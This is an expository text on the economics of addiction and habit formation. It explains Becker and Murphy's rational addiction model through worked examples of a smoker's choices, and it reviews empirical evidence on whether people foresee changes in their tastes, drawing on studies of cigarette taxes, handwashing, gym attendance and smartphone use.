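The habit forms as the animal learns how often the food is sweet. It has to choose its diet before it tastes the food, and each sweet meal makes it expect the next to be sweet too. If it has no idea at first how often this happens, and its stomach holds ten times the nutrient it needs, the first food makes up about 53 percent of its initial diet. The share rises to 54 percent after one sweet meal and 56 percent after two, and climbs towards two-thirds. Consumption today raises the appeal of consumption tomorrow, a property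 called adjacent complementarity that models of addiction rely on. The animal still aims to survive, as it always did, and its appetite grows because of what it has learned about food.

This explains only half of the habit model. It gives a reason for wanting more of something after consuming it, but the animal does not enjoy each meal less because of the last one, and its chance of survival improves as it learns. Smith and Tasnádi attribute harmful habits to a change in the environment. Refined sugar tastes as sweet as fruit and often contains no micronutrients, yet bodies that evolved among fruit still respond to it as they would to fruit. If the sweet food in the example is no better than the other, an animal that makes it two-thirds of its diet raises its risk of death from 2 percent to 2.25 percent. Smith and Tasnádi call a harmful addiction "a habit acquired under false pretenses" and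 extend the idea to alcohol and heroin.

Smith and Tasnádi's evidence comes mainly from opioids, the body's own morphine-like substances. Sweet food releases them in rats' brains. Drugs that block them make rats eat less, and people who take such drugs find tasty food less pleasant but don't report less hunger. This supports the claim that sweetness makes an animal want more of the same food. It does not show that animals adjust their diets by the kind of learning in the model, and Smith and Tasnádi acknowledge that conclusions about one class of drugs may not apply to others.

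## The theory of rational addiction

The habits described so far settle down. Paul's restaurant bill climbs for a few months and then stays at $133. Smokers, drinkers and heroin users are often less orderly. Some use more and more for years, and others stop overnight. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that a person with fixed preferences who plans ahead could do either. By "rational" they meant only that she follows a consistent plan to maximise her utility over time, however heavily she discounts the future. They also used "addiction" broadly, to cover work, music, religion and jogging.

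### The smoker's plan

Nora smokes. Her utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is the amount she smokes, y is everything else she consumes, and S is her consumption capital from past smoking. The stock changes at the rate

c − dS − h(D)

Smoking adds to the stock, and a fraction d of it wears off each year. D is the money the smoker spends to wear it down faster, for example on treatment, and h(D) is the amount this removes.

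She chooses a whole lifetime of y, c and D to maximise

∫ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

from now until her death. This is the discounted sum of earlier sections with time running continuously instead of in steps. Her spending over her lifetime can't exceed her initial wealth plus her earnings, all discounted at the interest rate. Earnings may depend on S too. In Becker and Murphy's example, heavy drinking on the job lowers the productivity of an airline pilot more than that of a janitor.

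Under her best plan, Nora smokes until the marginal utility of smoking equals its full price, p + A, where p is the market price and A is the present value of the later cost. A works as it did for heroin in the 1977 model, but the later cost now includes lost health and earnings. For a beneficial good such as running, A is subtracted from the price instead.

Suppose a pack costs $10 and does harm that starts at $4 a year and shrinks as the stock wears off. If σ is 0.5 and d is 0.3, that harm is worth 4/(σ + d) = $5 today, so the full price of the pack is $15. If Nora learns that the harm is twice as large as she thought, the full price rises to $20, although the shop still charges $10. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34 percent lower eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, a drop that is hard to explain if most smokers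 ignored the future.

A is fixed at $5 in this example, but in general it depends on how much Nora smokes later, because that affects the harm a cigarette does. Her later smoking also depends on A, so she has to work out her whole path of smoking at once.

### When smoking more today means smoking more later

To solve for the path, Becker and Murphy simplified. They assumed an endless life, a constant price, a rate of time preference equal to the interest rate, no spending on D, and quadratic utility, whose marginal utilities change along straight lines. Once Nora has chosen y as well as she can, her utility depends only on c and S. Call this function F. Three numbers describe its curvature:

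- F_cc, which is negative, is the change in the marginal utility of smoking as she smokes more.
- F_SS, also negative, shows how the harm from an extra unit of stock grows as the stock grows.
- F_cS is the change in the marginal utility of smoking as the stock grows. For cigarettes it is positive, because past smoking makes a cigarette more worth having.

Now suppose Nora finds that her stock is one unit larger than she had planned. A cigarette gives her F_cS more utility than before. It also does more future harm. The extra harm is −F_SS at first, and it fades for two reasons, because the extra unit of stock wears off at rate d and so does the effect of today's cigarette. Since she also discounts at rate σ, it adds up to −F_SS/(σ + 2d). She smokes more than she had planned if the extra utility is greater than the extra harm, or

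(σ + 2d)·F_cS > −F_SS

This is the condition for adjacent complementarity, a term that Becker and Murphy took from Ryder and Heal. When it holds, consuming more now leads a person who plans ahead to consume more later, and Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted to the good. A positive F_cS is necessary for adjacent complementarity but not sufficient. Smith and Tasnádi point out that later critics of the theory, who add uncertainty, weak self-control or emotional states, still assume adjacent complementarity.

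Whether Nora's smoking settles down depends on a second quantity:

B = d(σ + d) + F_SS/F_cc + (σ + 2d)·F_cS/F_cc

The gap between her stock and its steady-state level changes at a constant rate g, where

g = (σ − √(σ² + 4B))/2

If B is positive, then g is negative, so the gap shrinks and the steady state is stable. If B is negative, the gap grows and the steady state is unstable. In either case, she smokes d + g more than at the steady state for every unit by which her stock exceeds its steady-state level. Since F_cc is negative, a larger F_cS lowers B, so the most addictive goods have unstable steady states.

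### The same smoker at three strengths of addiction

Take σ = 0.5, d = 0.3, F_cc = −1 and F_SS = −0.25. Nora is quite impatient, since she gives utility a year away about 60 percent of the weight of utility today, and about a quarter of her stock wears off in a year if she stops smoking. The extra harm from a larger stock is 0.25/1.1, or about 0.23, so cigarettes are addictive for her if F_cS is above 0.23. B equals 0.49 − 1.1 × F_cS, which is negative when F_cS is above about 0.45.

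Suppose that in every case her steady state is a stock of 10, which she would maintain by smoking 3 packs a week. The table shows how many packs a week she smokes if she starts with a larger or smaller stock.

| | F_cS = 0.2 | F_cS = 0.3 | F_cS = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (σ + 2d)·F_cS, against 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Starting stock 14: now, and in ten years | 2.9, 3.0 | 3.3, 3.0 | 4.6, 7.0 |
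| Starting stock 6: now, and in ten years | 3.1, 3.0 | 2.7, 3.0 | 1.4, 0 |

With F_cS at 0.2, cigarettes are not addictive for Nora, even though past smoking makes each one more enjoyable. After a heavy year she cuts back a little because she knows that further smoking would do more damage than before.

At 0.3 she is addicted in a way many people would recognise from coffee. After a year of heavy smoking she wants more than usual, and she returns only slowly to 3 packs a week. Half of the excess stock is gone after about three years, compared with a little over two if her smoking did not respond to the excess.

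At 0.48, the steady state is unstable. She could stay at 3 packs a week only if her stock were exactly 10. With a stock of 14 she smokes 4.6 packs, more than the 4.2 that would keep the stock constant, so the stock grows and she smokes more the next year. With a stock of 6 she smokes too little to maintain it and stops within about seven years. She foresees this in both cases. So two people with the same tastes, income and prices can end up as a chain smoker and a non-smoker because one began with a somewhat larger stock.

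In the quadratic version, nothing stops consumption from rising once it starts to climb. Becker and Murphy therefore consider adding a term in S³ with a negative coefficient, which weakens the complementarity as the stock grows. Consumption then stops rising at a second, stable steady state with heavy use. Few people remain light users for long, since anyone near the unstable point moves away from it, towards abstention or heavy use. Becker and Murphy give cigarettes and cocaine as examples of this split. Alcohol consumption varies more smoothly across people, presumably because many drinkers are not addicted.

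### Quitting overnight

At 0.48, Nora can take years to stop. People with severe addictions often quit "cold turkey", stopping completely in a day. In the model, very strong complementarity causes this, although quitting so abruptly looks more like desperation than planning.

If F_cS rises to 0.7 and nobody can smoke more than 6 packs a week, smoking 3 packs a week forever still satisfies the usual conditions for a best plan when Nora's stock is 10. But she would gain 1.6 units of lifetime utility by either quitting today or doubling to 6 packs. Each cigarette is worth much more to her if she smokes many others, so a moderate plan gives her much of the harm without the full benefit. Doubling is better than quitting if her stock is just above 10, and quitting is better if it is just below. A small price rise or a piece of bad news can therefore push her straight from heavy smoking to none.

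Quitting abruptly is painful, and more so the stronger the addiction. The smoker accepts the pain because she expects a larger gain later. Becker and Murphy concluded that abrupt quitting can be explained without assuming weak will or limited self-control. Their theory implies that strong addictions end only abruptly, though weaker ones can fade gradually.

Becker and Murphy also explain why a rational smoker might try to quit and fail. She doesn't know which method will hurt least, so she may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, before she finds one that makes quitting worthwhile. They compare a smoker who says she wants to stop but can't to a single person who wants to marry but hasn't managed to. This explanation makes failed attempts consistent with the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a rational smoker who is still looking for a method and a smoker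 with no self-control would both say that they want to stop but can't.

### Prices now, later and for a while

Suppose cigarettes become permanently more expensive, by an amount that would cut Nora's smoking from 3 packs a week to 2 if her past smoking had no influence on her present smoking. Leave aside any effect on how rich she feels. With F_cS at 0.3 she cuts to 1.9 packs at once. Her stock then shrinks, which makes cigarettes less attractive, and she settles at 1.5. The long-run response in the quadratic model is proportional to

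d(σ + d)/(F_cc·B)

so it becomes larger as B approaches zero. More addicted people respond more to price in the long run, contrary to the common belief that addicts ignore prices. Becker and Murphy suggest that the belief may come from looking only at the first, modest response.

The effect can be even larger near an unstable steady state. With F_cS = 0.48, a smoker with a stock of 11 smokes 3.4 packs a week, and her smoking is increasing. A price rise only a tenth as large as the one above moves the unstable point from a stock of 10 to about 12. She cuts back only to 3.2 packs at first, but because her stock is now below the unstable point, her smoking keeps falling and she quits over the next two decades.

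The model also predicts that Nora will respond to a price rise before it happens. If F_cS is 0.3 and she learns that the price will go up in a year, she cuts down today from 3 packs to 2.95, because she expects to smoke less later and a stock built up today will then be worth less to her. As Murphy put it in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Kevin Murphy*, when people expect higher prices, "developing a taste for cigarettes is a more expensive habit". A myopic smoker would change nothing until the price rose. If F_cS is 0.2, Nora instead smokes very slightly more before the rise. *Testing Rational Addiction* (Dragone and Raggi, 2018) derives the same reversal for temporary future price rises in a version of the model with separate periods, when past use raises the enjoyment of a good but the effect is too weak for adjacent complementarity.

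For the same reason, a temporary price rise has less effect than a permanent one. A rise lasting a few days would cut Nora's smoking by 1 pack a week during the rise, while the permanent rise cuts it by 1.1 from the start because she also considers later prices. A short police crackdown on heroin should therefore reduce its use less than a lasting ban of the same severity. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1990) estimates that a 10 percent rise in cigarette prices cuts smoking by 3 percent if it lasts one period, and by 4 percent at first and 7.5 percent eventually if it is permanent. Economists have long disputed whether such estimates show foresight.

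### How a bad year can last a lifetime

So far Nora has started with a given stock. But people who have never smoked would all have a stock of zero, yet only some of them take up smoking. Becker and Murphy dealt with this by adding a term for life events that raise the stock directly, even without any consumption. Other events, such as a divorce or the loss of a job, lower a person's utility while making the addictive good more attractive.

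Suppose F_cS is 0.48 and Nora's stock is 8, so that she would gradually quit smoking if nothing changed. She spends a year in a very stressful posting, smoking 6 packs a week, and her stock rises to 11.1. When she comes home, the stress disappears and her smoking drops at once to 3.4 packs. But 3.3 packs are enough to keep her stock steady, so it grows, and in twenty years she is smoking nearly 6 packs a week. If she had smoked 4 packs a week during the posting, she would have come home with a stock of 9.4 and eventually quit.

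Becker and Murphy had American soldiers in Vietnam in mind. Most of the veterans who had become addicted to drugs there stopped after coming home, but many did not, and others switched to alcohol. The model can fit each of these outcomes by assuming that veterans brought back different stocks, but it does not predict who will stop. *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (Aissi, Ciotir and colleagues, 2026) models relapses as random jumps in the stock, which can be made more likely as the stock grows.

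If Nora expected the posting, she would smoke more beforehand, because she would know that she was going to smoke heavily anyway and that a larger stock would make those cigarettes more enjoyable.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, accept that bad events can start an addiction but object that the 1988 paper discusses this only informally. The 1988 paper shows why someone might keep up a harmful addiction but doesn't formally analyze why she would begin one. They fill the gap with a simpler model in which a person either uses a drug or refrains in each period. A traumatic event makes refraining painful for a while, and without the event she would never want the drug. They prove that if she carries out her own plans, the total damage can't exceed the discounted pain of refraining until the event is over.

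She could refrain throughout the trauma and then be free of the drug, so if she takes it up instead, the whole life that follows must look at least as good to her when the trauma begins. Suppose refraining would lower her utility by 10 units in each of three years, and her yearly discount factor β is 0.95. The trauma and any lifelong addiction that follows from it can then lower her utility by at most 10 + 9.5 + 9.0 = 28.5 units, as she judges it at the start. This is a serious problem for using the model to explain ruined lives. The model allows a bad year to cause a lifelong addiction, but only if the year itself was nearly as bad as the addiction.

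### Why the impatient drink and the patient jog

An impatient person gives less weight to both future harm and future benefits. In the earlier example, a $10 pack did harm at a rate of $4 a year. A run might do good at the same rate and take $20 worth of time. The table gives the full price of each for two people who differ only in σ.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pack of cigarettes | $15 | $21.40 |
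| Run | $15 | $8.60 |

The impatient person gives less weight to the future harm from smoking and the future benefits of running, so she smokes more and runs less. A higher d also leads her to smoke more and run less, because effects that wear off quickly matter less. Becker and Murphy concluded that alcoholics and drug addicts tend to be present-oriented, and joggers and religious people future-oriented.

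Impatience also affects whether a good is addictive. With F_cS at 0.3 and the other numbers as before, cigarettes are addictive for Nora only if σ is above about 0.23. If σ were 0.1, the left side of the condition would be 0.21, less than 0.25, and a heavy year would make her cut back. The same applies to beneficial goods, so running today is more likely to increase tomorrow's running for an impatient person than for a patient one, even though the impatient person runs less in total. When an addiction is strong enough, a higher σ probably makes consumption of the good rise faster over time, whereas for ordinary goods impatience shifts consumption earlier, so that it falls over time.

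Someone with no impatience in the usual sense may still act impatiently because she will die. Becker and Murphy approximate her σ by one divided by the number of years she has left, so ten remaining years give a σ of about 0.1. By this argument, old people should be more open to harmful addictions, other things equal. But other things are rarely equal, since old people are less healthy, and people with strong harmful addictions are less likely to reach old age.

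If σ is infinite, Nora ignores the future, and any good with a positive F_cS is potentially addictive. She still counts as rational in the model. Becker and Murphy ask whether someone who largely neglects the consequences of her actions should be called rational, and describe their concept of rationality as weak.

### Are the addicts happy?

Some critics of the earlier Stigler and Becker model, including the economist Gordon Winston, complained that it implies addicts are happy, whereas real addicts are often discontented and depressed.

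Becker and Murphy replied that an addict can make the best of her situation and still be very badly off. People often become addicted because they are unhappy, for instance after a death or a divorce. In their model, as in the 1977 one, stopping these people from using the drug would make them even worse off.

The reply meets the objection as stated. An addict in the model can be miserable for a long time, since a person with a high σ accepts large later harms in exchange for pleasure now. At σ = 0.5, harm ten years away counts for less than one percent of harm today. But a more troubling implication remains. Her addiction is still the best response to her circumstances, as she sees them, and she would repeat her decision if she were back at the start and knew only what she knew then. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, points out that governments would then need to give addictive behaviour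 no more special attention than any other consumption. *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* goes further in its abstract, calling theories of this kind "empirically unfalsifiable" and based on "wildly inaccurate assumptions". The charge of unfalsifiability is too strong for the 1988 model, which makes definite predictions about announced price changes. It fits better the practice of explaining any remaining puzzle with an unobserved stock or a stressful event.

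People can regret taking a drug if they didn't know how dangerous it would be for them. In Orphanides and Zervos (1992), *Rational addiction with learning and regret*, some people are more prone to harm than others, and people learn which kind they are only by using the drug. Suppose it gives everyone pleasure worth 10, but does harm worth 60 to one person in ten and none to the rest. The expected harm is 6, so trying it is a reasonable gamble, but the person who is harmed will still wish she had refused. Those most at risk are prone to addiction but believe that "it could not happen to them". Their choices are still the best they could make with what they knew. This accounts for addicts who regret starting more convincingly than the 1988 model does, though it is less convincing for those who knew the risks when they started.

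### One plan or several selves

Other theorists of the time, including Thomas Schelling, Jon Elster and Menahem Yaari, described addiction as a struggle between different personalities or preferences within one person. On this view, the side of Nora that wants to quit joins a support group while it is in control, to restrain the side that wants to smoke.

Becker and Murphy insisted that their disagreement with theories of warring selves was about more than words. Their Nora has one ranking of whole lifetimes, and her smoking today and next year are parts of a single plan. In their theory, someone who expects to smoke more next year smokes more now, whereas in theories of warring selves, someone who expects temptation takes precautions. Dragone and Raggi (2021) write in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* that the agent will carry out any optimal plan unless new information arrives.

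"A Theory of Rational Addiction" also explains binges as part of a single consistent plan, although they look like the clearest case of a person at odds with herself. Suppose overeating builds up two stocks: an appetite for food, which rises and fades quickly and makes eating more attractive, and body weight, which changes slowly and makes eating less attractive. Someone who begins with little of either eats more and more as her appetite grows. Her weight keeps rising after her appetite has levelled off, and eventually it makes her cut back. Her appetite then fades, which keeps her eating little even after she has started to lose weight. When her weight is low enough, the cycle begins again.

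Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, object that people can look ahead without being consistent. Present-biased smokers can respond to future prices and still fail to carry out their plans. Gruber and Köszegi point to smokers who seek out self-control devices to help them quit. The 1988 model can explain why a smoker would go to a clinic that makes withdrawal less painful, but not why she would pay only to put cigarettes out of her own reach, because someone who always follows her plan gains nothing from losing an option.

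### What the smoker chooses about her tastes

Nora has a good deal of control over how much she will want cigarettes later, because every pack she smokes or refuses changes S. She can also spend money on D to wear the stock down faster, and she does so until the last dollar prevents one dollar of future harm. If one pack adds $5 of future harm, she would pay up to $5 for a treatment that removed the effect of one pack. An extra unit of stock does more harm when she already has a lot of it, so heavy smokers should spend more on treatment than light ones, and they may do so while they continue to smoke.

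Everything else is given. Her utility function never changes, as in the 1977 model, and neither do the rate σ at which she discounts the future and the rate d at which past smoking wears off on its own. She does not choose the stressful events that raise her stock. Within those limits, she may knowingly make herself someone who wants cigarettes badly, because she judges that the cigarettes, or relief from a bad year, are worth the damage from the larger stock.

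## Whether people foresee how their tastes will change

Nora knows how each pack will affect her later desire for cigarettes, and she plans accordingly. Evidence on cigarettes, soap and smartphones suggests that real people partly foresee such changes. How much they act on that foresight depends a good deal on the setting.

Economists have looked for foresight in two ways. The first is to watch how people react to news. A smoker with foresight, such as Nora, cuts down a little as soon as she hears of a coming price rise, whereas a myopic smoker does not. The second is to ask people to forecast their own behaviour and later check the forecasts. The two methods can give different results, because someone may know that they will form a habit and still act as if they will not.

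### Cigarettes and next year's price

Becker, Grossman and Murphy published the first test of the theory's forward-looking part in 1994, using cigarette sales and prices in American states from 1955 to 1985. Their equation is easiest to follow if the stock is simply last year's smoking (d = 1). Suppose each pack smoked last year adds k to the marginal utility of a pack this year. A pack this year is then worth k·c_{t−1} more because of last year's smoking. It will also make next year's packs more enjoyable, which is worth βk·c_{t+1} today. Setting the marginal utility of smoking equal to its cost and rearranging gives

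c_t = a₀ + a·c_{t−1} + aβ·c_{t+1} − b·p_t

where p_t is this year's price and a is positive if cigarettes are addictive. For a myopic smoker the term in c_{t+1} disappears, so the test is whether this year's smoking rises with next year's.

A correlation between one year's smoking and the next doesn't show that people foresee how their tastes will change, because anything that makes people like cigarettes for several years would also produce it. Becker, Grossman and Murphy therefore used only the part of next year's smoking that could be attributed to prices, in effect testing whether people smoke less this year if the price is going to be higher next year. They found that people do, and later studies of cigarettes and other substances mostly agreed.

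Gruber and Köszegi doubted that these results showed foresight. Only 8 of the 160 state cigarette tax increases between 1973 and 1996 passed a year or more before they took effect, so smokers could rarely have known next year's price. Prices may also have risen fastest where smoking was already falling, for instance because tobacco firms charged more to make up for lost customers. Next year's price would then be correlated with this year's smoking even if no smoker thought ahead. In other fields, economists who find that a future price affects present behaviour usually conclude that their statistical analysis is flawed. When Gruber and Köszegi repeated the 1994 analysis and allowed each state its own trend, the key estimate changed sign.

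Their own test used the gap between when a legislature passed a tax increase and when smokers began to pay it. In 68 cases the gap was at least a full month, during which smokers could learn the new price from the news instead of guessing.

In November 1988 California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to about 6. People were stocking up because they foresaw the higher price, so the sales figures don't show whether they foresaw how their own tastes would change.

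Gruber and Köszegi used birth certificates, which since 1989 have recorded whether most American mothers smoke, and how much. They had data on about 4 million births a year up to 1996. The women smoked an average of just under 2 cigarettes a day, counting the 84 percent who did not smoke. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that a tax increase of 25 cents a pack cut smoking by about 0.09 cigarettes a day, or 4.5 percent, after a legislature had passed it but before it took effect. The effect remained when they allowed for state trends. It also seemed to depend on the size of the coming tax, so publicity about smoking at the time of the vote probably does not explain it.

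This is good evidence against pure myopia, at least for new mothers, who have unusual reasons to quit. It fits Nora less well than it first appears to. The figures imply that about half of the total response to a tax came before it took effect, whereas Nora, with two months' notice, would cut down by about 0.1 packs a week beforehand and by 1.1 once the price had risen. A stronger addiction would make the advance response larger, and the margin of error is wide enough that the data would also fit an effect a fifth as large. But some of these women may just have taken the announcement as an occasion to stop.

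### Why milk looked addictive

More embarrassingly, the 1994 equation made milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive when Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to national data in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*. By their estimates, Canadians were more addicted to milk than to cigarettes.

A made-up good shows how this can happen. Suppose its consumption, measured from its average, is each year 0.9 times last year's plus a random change, and its buyers don't look ahead. If an economist fits each year's consumption to that of the year before and the year after, both get a weight of about 0.5, because consumption drifts slowly and is nearly always close to its level in the years on either side. The economist would conclude that the good is addictive and, since the two weights are equal, that its buyers are perfectly patient, with a β of 1.

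Using only the part of future consumption that prices explain removes this error only if prices move for reasons unrelated to demand. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that false findings of addiction were likely whenever consumption drifted slowly or even a small part of the price variation came from demand.

Dragone and Raggi trace the problem to next year's consumption, which appears in the 1994 equation. The smoker's best plan satisfies that equation, but so do infinitely many others, and in nearly all of those consumption explodes. They solved for the best plan itself, in which this year's consumption depends on last year's consumption and on past, present and future prices, but not on future consumption. They then estimated this new equation on the same Canadian data. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets; an effect smaller than about twice its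 standard error may well be zero.

| | Weight on last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 (0.10) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.77 (0.16) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.83 (0.09) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.75 (0.13) | 0.136 (0.120) |

Consumption of all four goods is persistent, but next year's price clearly matters only for cigarettes. Dragone and Raggi conclude that cigarettes are rationally addictive and the other three goods are not.

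The method is better, but finding an effect for cigarettes and not for milk makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The estimate for milk is twice as large as the one for cigarettes, and it is statistically insignificant mainly because it is so imprecise. The test also still depends on Canadians having had some idea of next year's price, which Gruber and Köszegi had found hard to believe of Americans.

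### Soap dispensers in West Bengal

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random whom to tell about the future. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017) did this with handwashing in rural West Bengal, in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*. The experiment covered 2,943 households in 105 villages, according to Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*. Nearly 80 percent of participants knew that soap kills germs, but only 14 percent said they used it before eating. Asked why, many said they did not have the habit.

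The team gave some households a liquid soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every use. Some of these households also received regular reports on how often they had washed before the evening meal. Others received the reports plus tickets they could exchange for household goods. The reports and tickets stopped after four months.

Both worked while they lasted. Households with tickets washed their hands on 62 percent of evenings, compared with 36 percent for those with only a dispenser, according to the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022). The difference lasted some months after the tickets ended and then vanished. When winter returned, the households that had earned tickets were washing nearly twice as much as the others, which suggests that a seasonal habit had survived.

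To test foresight, the researchers told some households two months in advance that monitoring would begin, or that their tickets would triple. Everyone knew from the start that these households would be chosen by lottery, so being chosen should not have changed anyone's opinion of soap. A family that expects to care more about washing later has a reason to practise now, since the habit will make later washing easier.

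Households that expected monitoring washed 39 percent more than those that did not, and the gap widened as the date approached. Those expecting triple tickets washed no more than before. Hussam and colleagues think this also fits the theory, because tripling the tickets raised washing by only 8 percent when it happened, which left little to prepare for. The final paper, by Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), has the same main conclusion, that people wash more when they expect monitoring.

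This is probably the best evidence that ordinary people build up a habit on purpose. In the 2017 draft, however, monitoring raised washing by 23 percent, while expecting to be monitored raised it by 39 percent. This is odd, because someone who plans ahead would normally respond more to an event than to the expectation of it. Families who had heard that someone would soon be checking may have begun to act as though someone already were.

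### Gym visits that people expect to make

Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid students $100 to go to the gym eight times in a month and found that they kept going more often after the payments stopped. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the experiment at Berkeley in 2008 and asked whether people foresaw the habit. Their final sample was 111 students and staff who did not exercise regularly. All could earn $25 for one visit, and 54 could also earn $100 for going twice a week for four weeks.

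Before and after those four weeks, all the participants predicted how often they would go in five later weeks. Acland and Levy also offered them coupons that paid a few dollars per visit in a given week and asked how much money they would take instead. Someone who wants at least $6 for a coupon paying $2 a visit presumably expects to go about three times. The forecasts implied by these answers were close to the participants' direct predictions.

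Before the paid month, people predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many gym visits as they later made, and after it they still predicted 2 to 4 times as many. Acland and Levy attribute this to present bias that people do not recognise in themselves, which makes exercise seem worth the effort in advance but not on the day.

In the two months after the payments ended, the paid group attended 0.188 more times a week than the others, roughly double their earlier attendance. The winter break eliminated most of the difference. After the paid month, both groups lowered their forecasts, but the paid group lowered theirs by less, perhaps because experience had taught them about a habit they had not expected.

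That second finding has not held up. März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, showed that Acland and Levy had reported their statistics wrongly and that the correct ones do not confirm that a habit formed. If there was no habit, the participants were right not to predict one. A larger experiment, *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, also found no sign of a habit. It offered some of 836 new members of a private gym $30 or $60 for nine visits in their first six weeks, and the offers made no difference to how often they went afterwards. Those members also expected to go far more often than they did. The gym studies therefore show that people overrate their future willpower, but they show little about whether people can foresee a change in their tastes.

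### Phones, and knowing without acting

The most informative experiment measures both people's forecasts and how they respond in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid a random group $2.50 for every hour the participants cut from that time over three weeks, and told the group about the payment three weeks before it started.

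App use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the unpaid group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. So using the apps less made people want them less for a while.

When Allcott and colleagues asked participants to predict their use after the payments ended, the predicted drop closely matched the real one. Participants could have benefited from this knowledge by cutting down during the three weeks before the payments began, because a weaker habit would have made the paid weeks easier. But they cut down by only 12 percent of what the researchers' model implies for someone who takes the habit fully into account, and they may not have cut down at all.

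This result shows that people can foresee a change in their wants without acting on it. When asked, participants could describe how their wants would change, but when they picked up their phones they acted as if they did not know this. In the villages of West Bengal, people did act on what they foresaw. The difference may be that using soap before dinner is one deliberate act a day, and that the researchers had just announced a visit, while people reach for a phone many times a day without much thought. No experiment has yet compared the two cases directly.

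A second random group could set daily time limits for each app, which their phones then enforced. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks, although no one had to set a limit. People without limits regularly underestimated how much they would use the apps in the following weeks, by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. That error is far smaller than the ones people made about the gym.

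Allcott and colleagues used data from both groups to estimate how much of people's use comes from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what they would have chosen for themselves in advance. Lack of self-control directly adds about 22 minutes a day. Those extra minutes also strengthen the habit, which increases later use and brings the total to 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of all use. More than half of the excess therefore comes from habit formation. The calculation assumes that demand is linear and that habits fade at a steady rate.

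In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the same experiment and show how much people differ. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of the participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Short videos have since become far more common, so the figures for today's apps may differ. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, while much of the political argument concerns children.

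### Projecting today's tastes onto tomorrow

Allcott and colleagues describe their participants' behaviour as projection bias, an idea that George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin put into a formula in 2003. People understand which way their tastes will change, on this account, but underestimate how far. If S_now is a person's present stock and S_later the stock she will have, she expects the utility of consuming c later to be

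(1 − θ)·u(c, S_later) + θ·u(c, S_now)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. At θ = 0 she forecasts perfectly. At θ = 1 she assumes that her tastes will stay exactly as they are.

Someone with projection bias will pass up some tastes that would be worth the effort of acquiring, because she underestimates how much more she will enjoy them afterwards. If Ines's opera lectures only add to her training, she gives up 5 units this month for a gain worth 6.3 today, so she should go. But with θ at 0.5, she expects each opera night to be worth 1.5 times its old figure instead of twice. She then expects 29 from her best month, against her usual 26, so the gain seems to be worth only 2.7 today and she stays at home.

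The same error makes harmful habits look safer than they are. A person who has never smoked feels no craving now, so she underestimates how strong it will be if she starts. Once she is addicted, she makes the opposite mistake and expects the craving to be as strong after a year without cigarettes as it is today, so she may not try to quit.

Foreseeing only half of the change in tastes can still avoid most of the loss from myopia. In the earlier two-period example of habits, the foresighted person spent 33.3 in the first period and the myopic person spent 50. Someone with θ = 0.5 spends 38.6. Her mistake costs her about 1 percent of her wealth, compared with 13 percent for the myopic person.

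Much of the evidence comes from states that change faster than habits do, such as hunger. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later, and those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy. In a small experiment, heroin addicts valued an extra dose of a heroin substitute more when they were craving it than just after they had taken some, even if they would not get the extra dose for five days. People also buy more convertibles on sunny days. Allcott and colleagues wonder what these purchases show, since the buyers presumably don't expect the sunshine to last. Like the phone users, the buyers may know that the weather will change but not think of it while they choose.

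All these cases involve moods or appetites that people have experienced hundreds of times. If people misjudge tomorrow's hunger, they seem unlikely to be much better at predicting a taste they have never had, but the phone users forecast accurately, so this inference could be wrong.

### Other theories that fit the same facts

A smoker who cuts down before a price rise is looking ahead, but she may still be present-biased. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model, and the smoker in their version still has a reason to smoke less now if cigarettes will cost more next year. They found that the two versions respond to future prices so similarly that they could not distinguish them with their data, even though the two lead to very different cigarette taxes.

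As evidence of present bias, Gruber and Köszegi compare what smokers say they will do with what they then do. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said that they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent of that group had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, forecasts did not predict who would quit. Five years later, 72 percent of those who had expected to be smoking still smoked, as did 74 percent of those who had expected to stop. Adults do not do much better. The average smoker tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy could answer that these people were still searching for a method that worked, but Gruber and Köszegi find it hard to believe that smokers learn so slowly.

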